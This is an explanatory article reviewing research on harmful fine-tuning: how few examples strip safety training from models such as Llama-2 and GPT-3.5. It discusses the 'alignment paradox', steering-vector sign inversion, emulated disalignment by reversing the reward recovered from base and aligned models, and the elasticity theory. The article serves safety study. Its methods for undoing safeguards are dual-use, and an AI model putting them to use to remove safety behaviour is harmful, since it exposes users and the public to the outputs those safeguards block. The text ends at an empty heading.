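# Why safety fine-tuning can make later harmful fine-tuning cheaper

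## Safety training, harmful fine-tuning and three meanings of "cheaper"

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud, malware or violence, and to prefer acceptable answers to others. Researchers call this *safety training* or safety alignment, and they call a model that has been through it an *aligned model*. Safety training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so anyone who can change the weights further can also change the model's behaviour. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and modify (*open weights*). Others keep the weights private but sell further training as a service, in which customers upload examples and get access to an adapted model. In both cases,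 further training can make the model comply with requests it used to refuse, which is called *harmful fine-tuning* even if nobody intended it.

Experiments since 2023 have shown how little further training it takes to undo safety training, and researchers disagree about the reason. Some argue that safety training helps the attacker by sharpening the model's internal distinction between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, which further training can then reverse. Others think that safety training changes the model too little to last, or that nobody has yet shown that it helps attackers in general. They disagree partly because they use the word "cheaper" for different comparisons. Telling these comparisons apart requires some knowledge of the training methods and the ways of scoring harm.

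### How developers train a model

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The model reads a very large body of text and predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, write the quantity that pretraining minimises as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x_N \mid x_0,\dots,x_{N-1})\right],$$

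where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to token $x_N$ after the tokens before it. The product is a *base model*. It continues text fluently and has absorbed a great deal, harmful material included, but it is a poor assistant: given a question, it may well continue with more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning uses nearly the same formula on different data. Each example pairs a prompt with a desired response, and training raises the probability of that response given the prompt. In safety training, many examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. Nothing in the formula is specific to safety, so whether training makes the model safer or less safe depends only on the examples.

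In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves, by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_p \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_p \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_d \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

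Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_p$ the preferred response, $y_d$ the less preferred response, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ a frozen copy of it from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The expression falls when the model shifts probability from $y_d$ towards $y_p$ relative to the copy.

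All of these methods can update every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1% as many. This has made fine-tuning affordable for people without a data centre, whatever their purpose.

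Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually full account of the developer's costs for a fully open model family. Their 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of pretraining and about nine days of later training (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning) on 1,024 GPUs. They put the total at $2.75 million, at a rental price of two dollars per GPU hour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same recipe without the reinforcement learning, lists 2.1 million examples for the supervised stage and 150,000 pairs for DPO. Much of that material teaches conversation, mathematics and instruction following, so safety training for the Olmo model took at most about nine days, and probably much less.

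### How researchers score harmful compliance

The simplest score is the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. It is also misleading, because a model can agree to help and then produce nonsense. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built the measure that many later papers use. A grading model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

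$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. A compliant response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Vague or incoherent compliance also scores close to 0.

Souly and colleagues compared ways of scoring harm with human judgement, using 1,361 responses labelled by five people. Searching the text for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, nearly half the scale, while the StrongREJECT rubric was off by 0.01. The gap arose because jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, also tend to make its answers worse. Fine-tuning is a different kind of attack, but it can also damage a model while making it refuse less, and counting refusals will miss that damage.

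### The findings that began the debate

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service. They tested each model on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" was the share that received a 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than 20 US cents. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, in five updates of its weights, and to 80.3% with fifty. None of the test requests had appeared in the training data, so the models had learned something much more general than the examples.

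In the same paper, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the two models on popular collections of harmless instructions also made them more harmful. This result is more worrying for ordinary customers, because a business might use such data to adapt a chatbot. Llama-2's harmfulness rate rose from below 1% to between 12% and 19%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from about 5% to between 24% and 32%. The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against training for harmlessness, but did not decide between the two explanations.

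Later work has repeated both findings. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists several such studies, including one that removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. But harmless data does not affect every model's safety equally. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless conversations raised one Llama 3 model's StrongREJECT score from 0.09 to 0.83, while Meta's own safety-trained Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12. The first model had acquired its safety behaviour only recently, through a small correction to a version without refusals. Models described as "aligned" can acquire their safeguards in quite different ways, so a result for one may not hold for another.

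In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the evidence to eight open models from five organisations. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples for one hour on one GPU raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from 0–25.5% to 98.0–99.5%. They checked refusals by rule and then by hand. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, two annotators also rated how bad the answers were, and 76% got the highest of five grades. General ability hardly changed. The average score on six standard tests changed by a point or less for seven of the eight models and rose by 2.6 points for the other.

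In a third paper, *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs*, Yi, Ye and colleagues (2024) examined how much of this depends on having harmful examples at all. They compared several kinds of training material for "reverse alignment", their name for fine-tuning that reverses safety training. The figures below come from one of their four test sets, and ChatGPT judged whether each response answered the harmful request.

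| Further training on | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Baichuan2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (the aligned model) | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| harmless, helpful conversations | 1.5–1.9% | 16–32% |
| material that the aligned model itself produced | 81% | 59% |
| hand-made harmful answers | 98% | 72% |
| preference pairs with the harmful answer preferred | 0.8% | 80% |

An attacker evidently does not need a hand-made collection of harmful answers, though having one helps. Reversed preferences had no effect on Llama-2 in this test and a nearly total effect on Baichuan2, although Yi and colleagues suspect that part of that gap comes from how tightly the training held each model to its starting point. Harmless data barely affected Llama-2 here but had a larger effect on the same 7-billion-parameter model in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different harmless data and different judges, and Yi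 and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning while Qi and colleagues updated all the weights. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

These models are several generations old, but the amount of training data needed has not grown since. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that further training on a single prompt was enough to weaken the safeguards of 15 newer open models.

### Cheaper than what?

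Nobody in this debate denies that harmful fine-tuning is cheap. To ask whether safety training makes it *cheaper*, one needs a definition of cost and something to compare it with. For the definition, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) supplies most of the parts. It describes the attacker by a training budget and lets the defender choose a threshold $\phi$, the most harm that the defender will accept on some measure $f$. Attack cost is then the least training that takes the model past the threshold:

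$$A(M) = \min\{\,t : f(M_t) > \phi\,\},$$

where $M_t$ is model $M$ after an amount $t$ of harmful fine-tuning. One can count $t$ in examples, training steps, computing time or money. In the terms of that paper, a defence gives weak resistance if it pushes $A(M)$ beyond what the attacker can afford, and strong resistance if no amount of training ever reaches $\phi$.

The most common claim is that undoing safety training takes fewer resources than doing it. If the developer used resources $S$ to turn a base model $B$ into an aligned model $M$, the claim is that $A(M) < S$. Early papers tested this by comparing the two amounts for a single model. Yang and colleagues put the safety data for Llama-2-13B-Chat at 100,000 examples, over five rounds of training, compared with the 100 examples they used to undo it. Ji and colleagues' definition of "inverse alignment" requires that the reversal use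 far less data than the alignment. The claim holds by a wide margin for the models in these studies.

It is also unsurprising that undoing safety training costs less than the training itself. A developer has to pay people to write and compare responses, and has to produce refusals across thousands of topics and phrasings while keeping the model useful. An attacker only has to restore behaviour for which the model already has the knowledge from pretraining. But this difference is not evidence that safety training lowered the attacker's costs. Suppose that a base model would have answered harmful requests anyway, so that $A(B) = 0$, and that after safety training the attacker must spend twenty cents. The developer has got very little for its money, but safety training has still raised the attacker's costs.

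A different claim is that an aligned model costs less to make harmful than its own base model ($A(M) < A(B)$). This claim doesn't involve the developer's expenses. Testing it requires running the same attack, with the same threshold, on two models of one lineage, one from before the safety training and one from after it. None of the three papers that began the debate made that comparison. Yang and colleagues explained that they skipped base models because those follow instructions badly, which makes the aligned versions easier to misuse.

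That remark points to a problem with comparing base and aligned models. A base model may score low on StrongREJECT because it rambles, even though nothing restrains it, so attackers must first teach it to answer questions. An aligned model has already learned to do that. It could therefore be easier to make harmful purely because it was trained to be helpful, even if its safety training contributed nothing or made the attack harder. Separating the two effects requires a third model, trained from the same base to be helpful but not to refuse.

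Models suitable for testing this are becoming easier to find. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what training after pretraining changes inside a model, used three open base models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus) whose developers have published a copy after each training stage. An experimenter can attack each copy in turn and compare how difficult the attack is. But these copies don't isolate the effect of safety training, because a stage like OLMo 3's supervised one serves many purposes at once. To isolate it, someone has to train a matching model that leaves out only the safety training.

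The boldest claim is that the more safety training a model has had, the less effort harmful fine-tuning takes. West and Aydin (2024) suggest in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for others to turn it towards opposing ones. Testing this requires a series of models from the same base that differ only in their amount of safety training, rather than a single before-and-after pair. The test would measure how much effort it takes to attack each model.

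Yang and colleagues list the amount of safety data for each model next to the outcome of the attack, but their results don't form such a series because the models have different base models and different makers. The amounts range from about 70,000 to 200,000 examples and the outcomes from 98.0% to 99.5%, with no pattern between them. The attack was also strong enough to push every model to the top of the scale. If it had succeeded on one model after 20 examples and on another after 90, both would look the same after 100. The table therefore provides no evidence for the claim and hardly any against it.

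The last two claims are paradoxical because each says that a safeguard reduces the effort an attacker needs. If either is true, a developer who wanted only to make harmful fine-tuning difficult would do better with less safety training, or none. The claim that safety training takes less effort to undo than to do implies only that the safeguard is weak. Either paradoxical claim could also be true without the other. The effort needed for an attack might fall after a small amount of safety training and then stay the same however much the developer adds. Or it might rise at first, as the model learns to refuse, and fall later without dropping below the level for the base model. More safety training would then make the attack easier, but the aligned model would still be harder to attack than its base. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the other, and the thousand-to-one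 ratios from 2023 are not evidence for either.

### Cost, speed and final harm

A second source of confusion is that experimenters measure different things during the attack. Attack cost is the amount of training it takes for the model to cross a stated threshold. Many papers instead report how steeply safety falls at the start, or how harmful the model is at the end.

An invented example shows how far these meanings of "cheaper" can diverge. A thoroughly aligned model starts at a harm score of 0.02 and gains 0.010 with every harmful example, while a lightly aligned one starts at 0.40 and gains 0.005. The thoroughly aligned model deteriorates twice as fast, but it needs more examples to reach a threshold of 0.70 (68 against 60) because it starts further away. If the threshold is 0.90, it needs fewer (88 against 100). In this example, whether extra alignment reduces the number of examples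 an attack needs depends entirely on the threshold, so a claim about that number means little unless it specifies one.

The clearest experimental case comes from Ji and colleagues, who trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell faster at first in the models trained on more safe data, then the decline slowed and levelled off. This result describes the speed of the decline. Comparing how many unsafe examples an attack needs also requires choosing a safety threshold and finding where each model's curve crosses it.

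Some early results allow a rough estimate of how many examples it takes to reach a given rate of harmful output. Yang and colleagues got violation rates of 93.0% on Llama-2-13B-Chat with 50 examples, 99.5% with 100 and 100% with 500. Reaching 90% therefore took at most 50 examples, and reaching 99% took between 50 and 100. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, reaching a harmfulness rate of 80% took at most ten examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo and between ten and fifty for Llama-2. Both studies tested only a few dataset sizes, so these ranges are wide and could easily hide a real difference between two models or suggest one that doesn't exist.

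Final harm is the easiest of the three quantities to measure. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) compares it across 21 models, allowing at most a 10% loss of general ability. Final harm shows how harmful a model can become, but it is a poor measure of how much training the attack needs, because two models can end at the same score after very different amounts. And because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, a more capable model can end with a higher score than a weaker one even if its refusals were just as hard to remove.

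## The view that safety training gives attackers a clear direction to reverse

The claim that more safety training makes a model easier to corrupt needs explaining, because a safeguard would seem to hinder attackers. West and Aydin propose a mechanism, which they call the AI alignment paradox, in a three-page opinion column. *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, published the column in March 2025.

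West and Aydin argue that nobody can know what is good without knowing what is bad. Developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour. Anthropic, for example, presents its training method as a route to "harmlessness". Aligning a model therefore means teaching it to tell good outputs from bad ones, and aligning it better means sharpening that distinction. Once training has decorrelated the distinction from everything else that varies in the data, West and Aydin argue, it may be easier to invert the model's behaviour along it without changing other behaviour. They call this a "sign-inversion" attack.

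The column conflates two properties. One is how sharply the model distinguishes harmful outputs from harmless ones. The other is *separability*, meaning how far someone can change harmful behaviour inside a model without changing its other abilities. A model might recognise dangerous chemistry questions almost perfectly but use the same internal features to understand chemistry, so reversing the distinction would also damage its chemistry skills. A sharper distinction therefore doesn't guarantee that an attacker can reverse it cleanly, because that also requires separability.

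West and Aydin name three kinds of manipulation. "Input tinkering" means jailbreak prompts, "output tinkering" means using a second model to rewrite the first one's answers so that they express opposite values, and "model tinkering" means changing the model itself. Only model tinkering covers harmful fine-tuning of the aligned model, and they mention fine-tuning briefly. Their example of model tinkering uses a different technique that leaves the weights unchanged.

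### The picture of separated internal states

While a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the model's internal state, from which the later layers work out the next token. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. West and Aydin imagine a prompt about Vladimir Putin that a model could answer in a favourable, neutral or hostile way. If $v(x)$ is the state just before a neutral answer to prompt $x$, and $v^+(x)$ the state just before a favourable one, then

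$$v^+(x) \approx v(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every prompt. Researchers call $c$ a steering vector. They usually estimate it by averaging the states that go with each kind of answer and subtracting one average from the other. Adding $c$ to the state while the model is running pushes the answer one way, and subtracting it pushes the answer the other way.

The column has a drawing of two models. In the strongly aligned model, the states that lead to misaligned answers form a cloud well away from the other states, so adding $c$ moves a neutral state into that cloud. In the weakly aligned model, the clouds overlap, and the same shift doesn't reliably produce a misaligned answer.

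An example with invented numbers shows why the gap would matter. Suppose the states for acceptable answers are centred on −1 along some line, those for unacceptable answers are centred on +1, and both groups follow a bell curve. Adding 2 to each acceptable state moves the first group on top of the second. About 99% of the shifted states end up on the unacceptable side of the midpoint if each group has a standard deviation of 0.4, but only about 75% do if it is 1.5.

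The drawing is a sketch, not a plot of measurements, and the column reports no experiment. Its headline claim is hedged with a "may", a word missing from an earlier version, *There and Back Again* (West and Aydin, 2024).

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied six models already trained to follow instructions, using 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. They divided the squared distance between the two average states by the spread of the states around those averages. This ratio correlated strongly with how far steering shifted the model's preference between answers (r = 0.76), and the correlation barely changed when they allowed for differences between the question sets. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*,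 found the same pattern across 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat, but steering moved about a third of individual answers in the wrong direction, and for some behaviours half of them.

Both studies compare different behaviours within finished models, and they support the idea that well-separated behaviours are easier to steer. The paradox depends on safety training separating the *same* behaviour further and so making it easier to steer. Neither study can show this, because neither included a base model. They also don't establish that steering leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. Bhattarai and Alhanai looked only at multiple-choice answers, and they warn that stronger separation might improve steering while making the model's ordinary writing worse.

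Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compared models before and after safety training. Most of their experiments used small models trained on an artificial language, in which some combinations of task and object counted as unsafe. They then checked the main findings on Llama-2 and Llama-3. Safety training produced distinct clusters of internal states for safe and unsafe inputs, and more effective training methods put the clusters further apart. After safety training, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variation in the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% for the leading direction in the safe cluster. That direction is a plausible candidate for the one attackers could reverse. Orgad and colleagues have examined whether safety training creates this separation between clusters or takes over one left by pretraining.

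Yet the same methods that pushed the clusters apart also made the models harder to attack with prompts. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found, across several alignment methods, that fewer attacks succeeded when the separation was greater, and they treat separation as a sign of safety.

These results are evidence against the paradox for prompts, but they don't settle whether it holds for changes to the model. Jain and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks produce internal states much like those of safe inputs. An attacker who can only write prompts has to find words with that effect, and a wide gap between the safe and unsafe clusters plausibly makes such words harder to find. An attacker who can edit the internal state directly can cross a gap of any width by adding a vector, once they have measured it. A wide gap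 could therefore protect a model offered only through a paid service while making an open-weight model easier to attack.

If the weakness is that a model's values can be separated from its other abilities, one remedy is to integrate them more closely. In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), West, Aydin and three co-authors describe present-day alignment as a coating on a finished model. They propose rewriting the pretraining text so that the model learns values together with facts, which they expect to make knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate. They offer this as a suggestion and have not tested it. If it worked, it would narrow the paradox, because developers could align a model more thoroughly and also make it harder to invert. The weakness would then come from adding values last rather than from alignment itself.

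### Reading a reward off two models

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, put a similar intuition into mathematical form. They work with output probabilities, so their argument doesn't depend on any picture of internal states. It begins with the aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right).$$

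Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's response probabilities move away from those of the base model. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{\text{align}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)}.$$

Training multiplies the base probability of each response by a factor that rises with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

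$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{align}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x).$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this equation to derive DPO and proved that the last term can be ignored, because it depends only on the prompt. It changes the reward of every response to that prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which model is best. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the equation applies to any fine-tuned model, however it was trained, because one can treat the model as the best solution for some reward.

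So anyone who has both models can recover a reward by comparing them. The reward is high for responses that training made more likely and low for those it made less likely. If the training was safety training, harmful responses to harmful requests should get a low reward. This has to be tested, because the mathematics guarantees that a reward exists but not that it relates to safety. Zhou and colleagues tested it on harmful requests for which people had already marked one response as better than another. In several model families, the recovered reward was higher for the safe responses than for the harmful ones, although their plots cover only the lowest 15% of the scores.

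The last step is to turn the reward around. Replace $r$ with $-\alpha r$, where the positive number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the reversal counts against the penalty for leaving the base model. The same exact solution then gives

$$\pi_{\text{reversed}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\alpha r(x,y)} \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha+1}}{\pi_{\text{align}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

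The aligned model's probability is in the denominator, so the more firmly safety training suppressed a response, the more the reversal favours it.

Take a request with two possible responses, a harmful answer and a refusal, and set $\alpha = 0.5$. The base model gives the harmful answer with probability 0.30. If safety training cut this to 0.10, the harmful answer has weight $0.30^{1.5}/0.10^{0.5} \approx 0.52$ and the refusal has weight $0.70^{1.5}/0.90^{0.5} \approx 0.62$. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives 0.46. More effective safety training leads to a worse result:

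| Probability of the harmful answer after safety training | Probability after reversal |
|---|---|
| 0.30 (training changed nothing) | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 |

The paradox is simplest when a model has only two possible responses. In that case, it follows from algebra alone that later harmful fine-tuning restores more probability to the harmful answer than safety training removed.

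Real models have many more than two possible responses, and training a model to be a good assistant suppresses many of them for reasons unrelated to harm. Suppose that the base model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.30, a harmless one with probability 0.60 and nonsense with probability 0.10, and that training changes these to 0.01, 0.989 and 0.001. With $\alpha = 0.5$, reversal raises the harmful answer to about 0.53, but it also raises nonsense to 0.32. With $\alpha = 1$, nonsense reaches 0.52 and the harmful answer falls back to 0.46. The recovered reward covers everything that training changed, so reversing it also brings back the base model's other faults. Reversal can avoid this only if the two models differ in little besides safety, which is West and Aydin's condition that the distinction be isolated from everything else.

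### What happened when Zhou and colleagues tried it

A language model chooses tokens one at a time, so nobody can apply the formula directly to whole responses. Zhou and colleagues applied it token by token, an approximation they took from Mitchell and colleagues. They call the method "emulated" disalignment because it involves no training.

The researchers tested the reversal on four families of open models, using two automatic classifiers to judge whether each response was harmful. The average share of harmful responses was between 15% and 27% for base models instructed to behave badly, and between 27% and 58% after the reversal. Part of this increase did not come from safety training. When the researchers replaced the safety-trained model with the same base model given a benign instruction, the share still reached between 17% and 48%. Using the safety-trained model added another 6 to 10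 percentage points, depending on the family, which is much less than the doubling of harm reported in the paper's abstract.

The averages also mix harmful requests with harmless ones. For Llama-2, the classifiers flagged 46% of responses to harmful requests, up from 32%, and 28% of responses to harmless ones, up from 11%. In one published example, a model answered an innocent question about Thanksgiving with an abusive tirade. A model that does this has changed in more than one respect, so this is not the simple inversion that West and Aydin describe. The classifiers flag offensive text whether or not it would help anyone do harm, so StrongREJECT might have shown a smaller effect. As $\alpha$ increased, harm usually rose and then fell, and some responses at higher values were repetitive or meaningless, much as in the three-response example above.

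These model families differ in too many ways to show whether *stronger* safety training gives a worse result, so Zhou and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses in a public collection of human judgements. The resulting base model could hold a conversation but had not learned to favour the safe answers. They then used DPO to train seven aligned models from it, which differed only in how heavily training weighted the preferences against staying close to the base model. The strongest weighting was 64 times the weakest. They reversed each aligned model using the formula. For comparison, they trained another seven models from the same base on the opposite goal, which they call direct disalignment. A separate reward model, fitted to the same human judgements, scored the safety of responses to harmful requests.

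Over most of the range of alignment strengths, safer aligned models became more harmful after reversal, as the formula implies. The emulated version was even more harmful than direct disalignment, although it was meant only to approximate it and required no training. This pattern broke at the strongest setting, where the emulated models were much less harmful than the directly trained ones. For one request that the paper shows in full, the safety score after reversal fell from 1.31 at the weakest alignment to −3.75 at the second strongest, then rose to −1.44 at the strongest.

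Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to the token-by-token approximation. The reversed models had begun to give very short replies, which left little room for harmful content. A gentler reversal still worked on the strongest models, so the failure does not prove that enough safety training protects a model. It does mean that the relationship in the table above holds only within limits, even in an experiment designed to show it.

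This experiment comes closer than any of the early studies to the series of models needed to test the boldest claim, but the annotators' judgements covered helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the stronger settings trained the model harder on both. The scores also mix the two, so a low score means a response is the opposite of what the annotators liked, which can include being rude or useless.

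### The harm reached and the cost of fine-tuning

The reversal requires the output probabilities of an aligned model and of a base model that uses the same set of tokens. The two need not come from the same family, although pairs from one family usually gave worse results for safety. Someone who has only the aligned model cannot carry out the reversal, so developers have a reason to consider whether to release base and aligned models together. An attacker with both models already has one without safety training. Safety training can still give that attacker something new, because the aligned model provides a way to make the base model more harmful than it was.

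The method involves no harmful fine-tuning, so it uses zero examples and zero training steps however strongly the model is aligned. Alignment strength therefore affects how harmful the result is, but not how much training the attack needs. Even direct disalignment, the only part of the experiment that trained a model towards harm, started from the base model. Zhou and colleagues never measured how much further training it took to undo the safeguards in a safety-trained model.

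A result from OpenAI suggests that harmful fine-tuning may not need a direction supplied by safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) includes a test on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request and never trained to refuse. Fine-tuning it on incorrect answers in a narrow area made it behave badly in many unrelated areas, about as badly as versions with ordinary safety training. If attackers depended on a distinction that safety training had sharpened, this model should have misbehaved less. The comparison again measures how bad the models became, not how quickly, and broad misbehaviour after narrow training is not quite the same as answering harmful requests.

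The two-response example gives a reason to expect the opposite of the paradox for fine-tuning. To bring the harmful answer back to the base model's probability of 0.30, an attacker has to multiply its odds by about 4 if safety training cut the probability to 0.10, and by about 42 if safety training cut it to 0.01. A steering vector or a reversed reward makes either change in a single calculation, but fine-tuning takes many steps, and each one adds to the attacker's cost. Thorough safety training could still make the attack cheaper, but only if it made each step move the model far enough to compensate for the larger change needed.

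## The view that aligned models return quickly to their earlier behaviour

A thoroughly aligned model might move further with each step of harmful fine-tuning because it tends to return to its earlier behaviour. Ji and colleagues call a language model *elastic* if a little further training undoes the effects of a much larger amount of alignment training. They divide elasticity into two parts. *Resistance* is a pretrained model's tendency to keep the behaviour it learned in pretraining. *Rebound* is a fine-tuned model's fast return towards its earlier behaviour when trained in the opposite direction, and they say that deeper alignment makes this return faster.

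Ji and colleagues expect the same return to earlier behaviour after training on any trait, and they tested this on the sentiment of film reviews as well as on safety. West and Aydin instead trace the weakness to the way a model learns good from bad. Ji and colleagues' work won a Best Paper award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025.

### Training as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving probable tokens short codes and improbable tokens long ones. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The expected length of the compressed text is the pretraining loss summed over the tokens, apart from the base of the logarithm. Ji and colleagues therefore treat a model's loss on a dataset as a measure of how compactly the model could store that dataset. They divide the compressed length by the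 original length to get a compression rate, and a lower rate means the model fits the data better.

To work out what happens when several datasets compete, they replace the language model with something simpler. They arrange all the responses in a dataset as a branching tree, in which each path spells out one response and each branch has a probability. A model of limited size can learn only the upper layers of the tree, and a bigger model can learn more of them. When the training data consists of several datasets $\mathcal{D}_1, \mathcal{D}_2, \dots$, the model learns one tree for all of them, and each dataset counts in proportion to its size:

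$$p^{\mathcal{D}} = \frac{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|\; p^{\mathcal{D}_i}}{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|}.$$

The theorem concerns three datasets: a huge one for pretraining ($\mathcal{D}_p$), a much smaller one for alignment ($\mathcal{D}_a$) and a smaller one still for later training ($\mathcal{D}_t$). Write $\gamma_p$ and $\gamma_a$ for the model's compression rates on the pretraining and alignment data. In the version on the project's website, hosted by Peking University, the theorem reads

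$$\frac{d\gamma_a}{dl} = \Theta\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_p}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_p|}{|\mathcal{D}_a|}, \qquad l = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_t|}{|\mathcal{D}_a|},$$

where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". As the later training grows, the model gets worse at the alignment data and slightly better at the pretraining data, and the first change is about $k$ times as large as the second. Pretraining datasets are often many thousands of times larger than alignment datasets, so $k$ is very large.

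A small invented example shows where the relation comes from. Suppose the pretraining text contains 10,000 passages of ordinary prose, 10,000 refusals and 10,000 harmful answers. Safety training adds 300 refusals, so the pretraining dataset is $k = 100$ times as large as the alignment dataset. Somebody then adds 30 harmful answers, which reduces the refusals' share of the mixture. If the model's probabilities match the mixture, the encoding length of a refusal rises by 0.00099 nats (natural-logarithm units). The average encoding length of a pretraining passage falls by 0.0000089 nats, because the extra harmful answers bring the mixture back towards equal thirds. The change for the alignment data is about 110 times as large, close to $k$.

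Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the same force $F$ acts through both springs, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness:

$$F = k_1\,\Delta l_1 = k_2\,\Delta l_2.$$

Here $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the springs' stiffnesses, and $\Delta l_1$ and $\Delta l_2$ are the distances they stretch. For a language model, stiffness corresponds to the size of a dataset, and stretch corresponds to the change in how far the model's output probabilities differ from that dataset. Pretraining acts as the very stiff spring and hardly stretches, so safety training takes up nearly all of the deformation.

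### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets at once, but fine-tuning comes last and uses only the new examples, which gives them far more influence than their number would suggest. If order made no difference, 100 harmful examples would change almost nothing in a model pretrained on trillions of tokens, yet Yang and colleagues removed nearly all refusals from their models with 100 examples. The theorem may get the ratio between the two changes right, but it can't explain why either is large.

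The direction of the change also depends on the assumption that the alignment data and the later data each resemble a part of the pretraining data. In the body of Ji and colleagues' paper, the model gets worse at both the alignment data and the pretraining data, while in the appendix it gets worse at the alignment data and better at the pretraining data. The version on the Peking University site reaches the appendix's conclusion by making this assumption. The example above needs it too. If the pretraining text had contained no harmful answers, adding 30 of them would have made the model worse at refusals and at pretraining text by the same 0.00099, and it would have moved away from both. So the theory predicts a *return* only if later training repeats something from pretraining. That is plausible for many harmful answers, but less so for a company's private customer records.

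Ji and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is a different assumption, that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. They call for studies of the distribution's real form.

The theorem compares two datasets within one model, not a thoroughly aligned model with a lightly aligned one, so it doesn't imply that deeper alignment makes the return faster. In the example, raising the number of refusals in safety training from 300 to 3,000 makes the later rise in their cost slightly smaller (0.00091 instead of 0.00099). This fits the spring analogy, in which a larger alignment dataset would be a stiffer spring. The claim about deeper alignment therefore rests on experiments.

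### Going back and going forward

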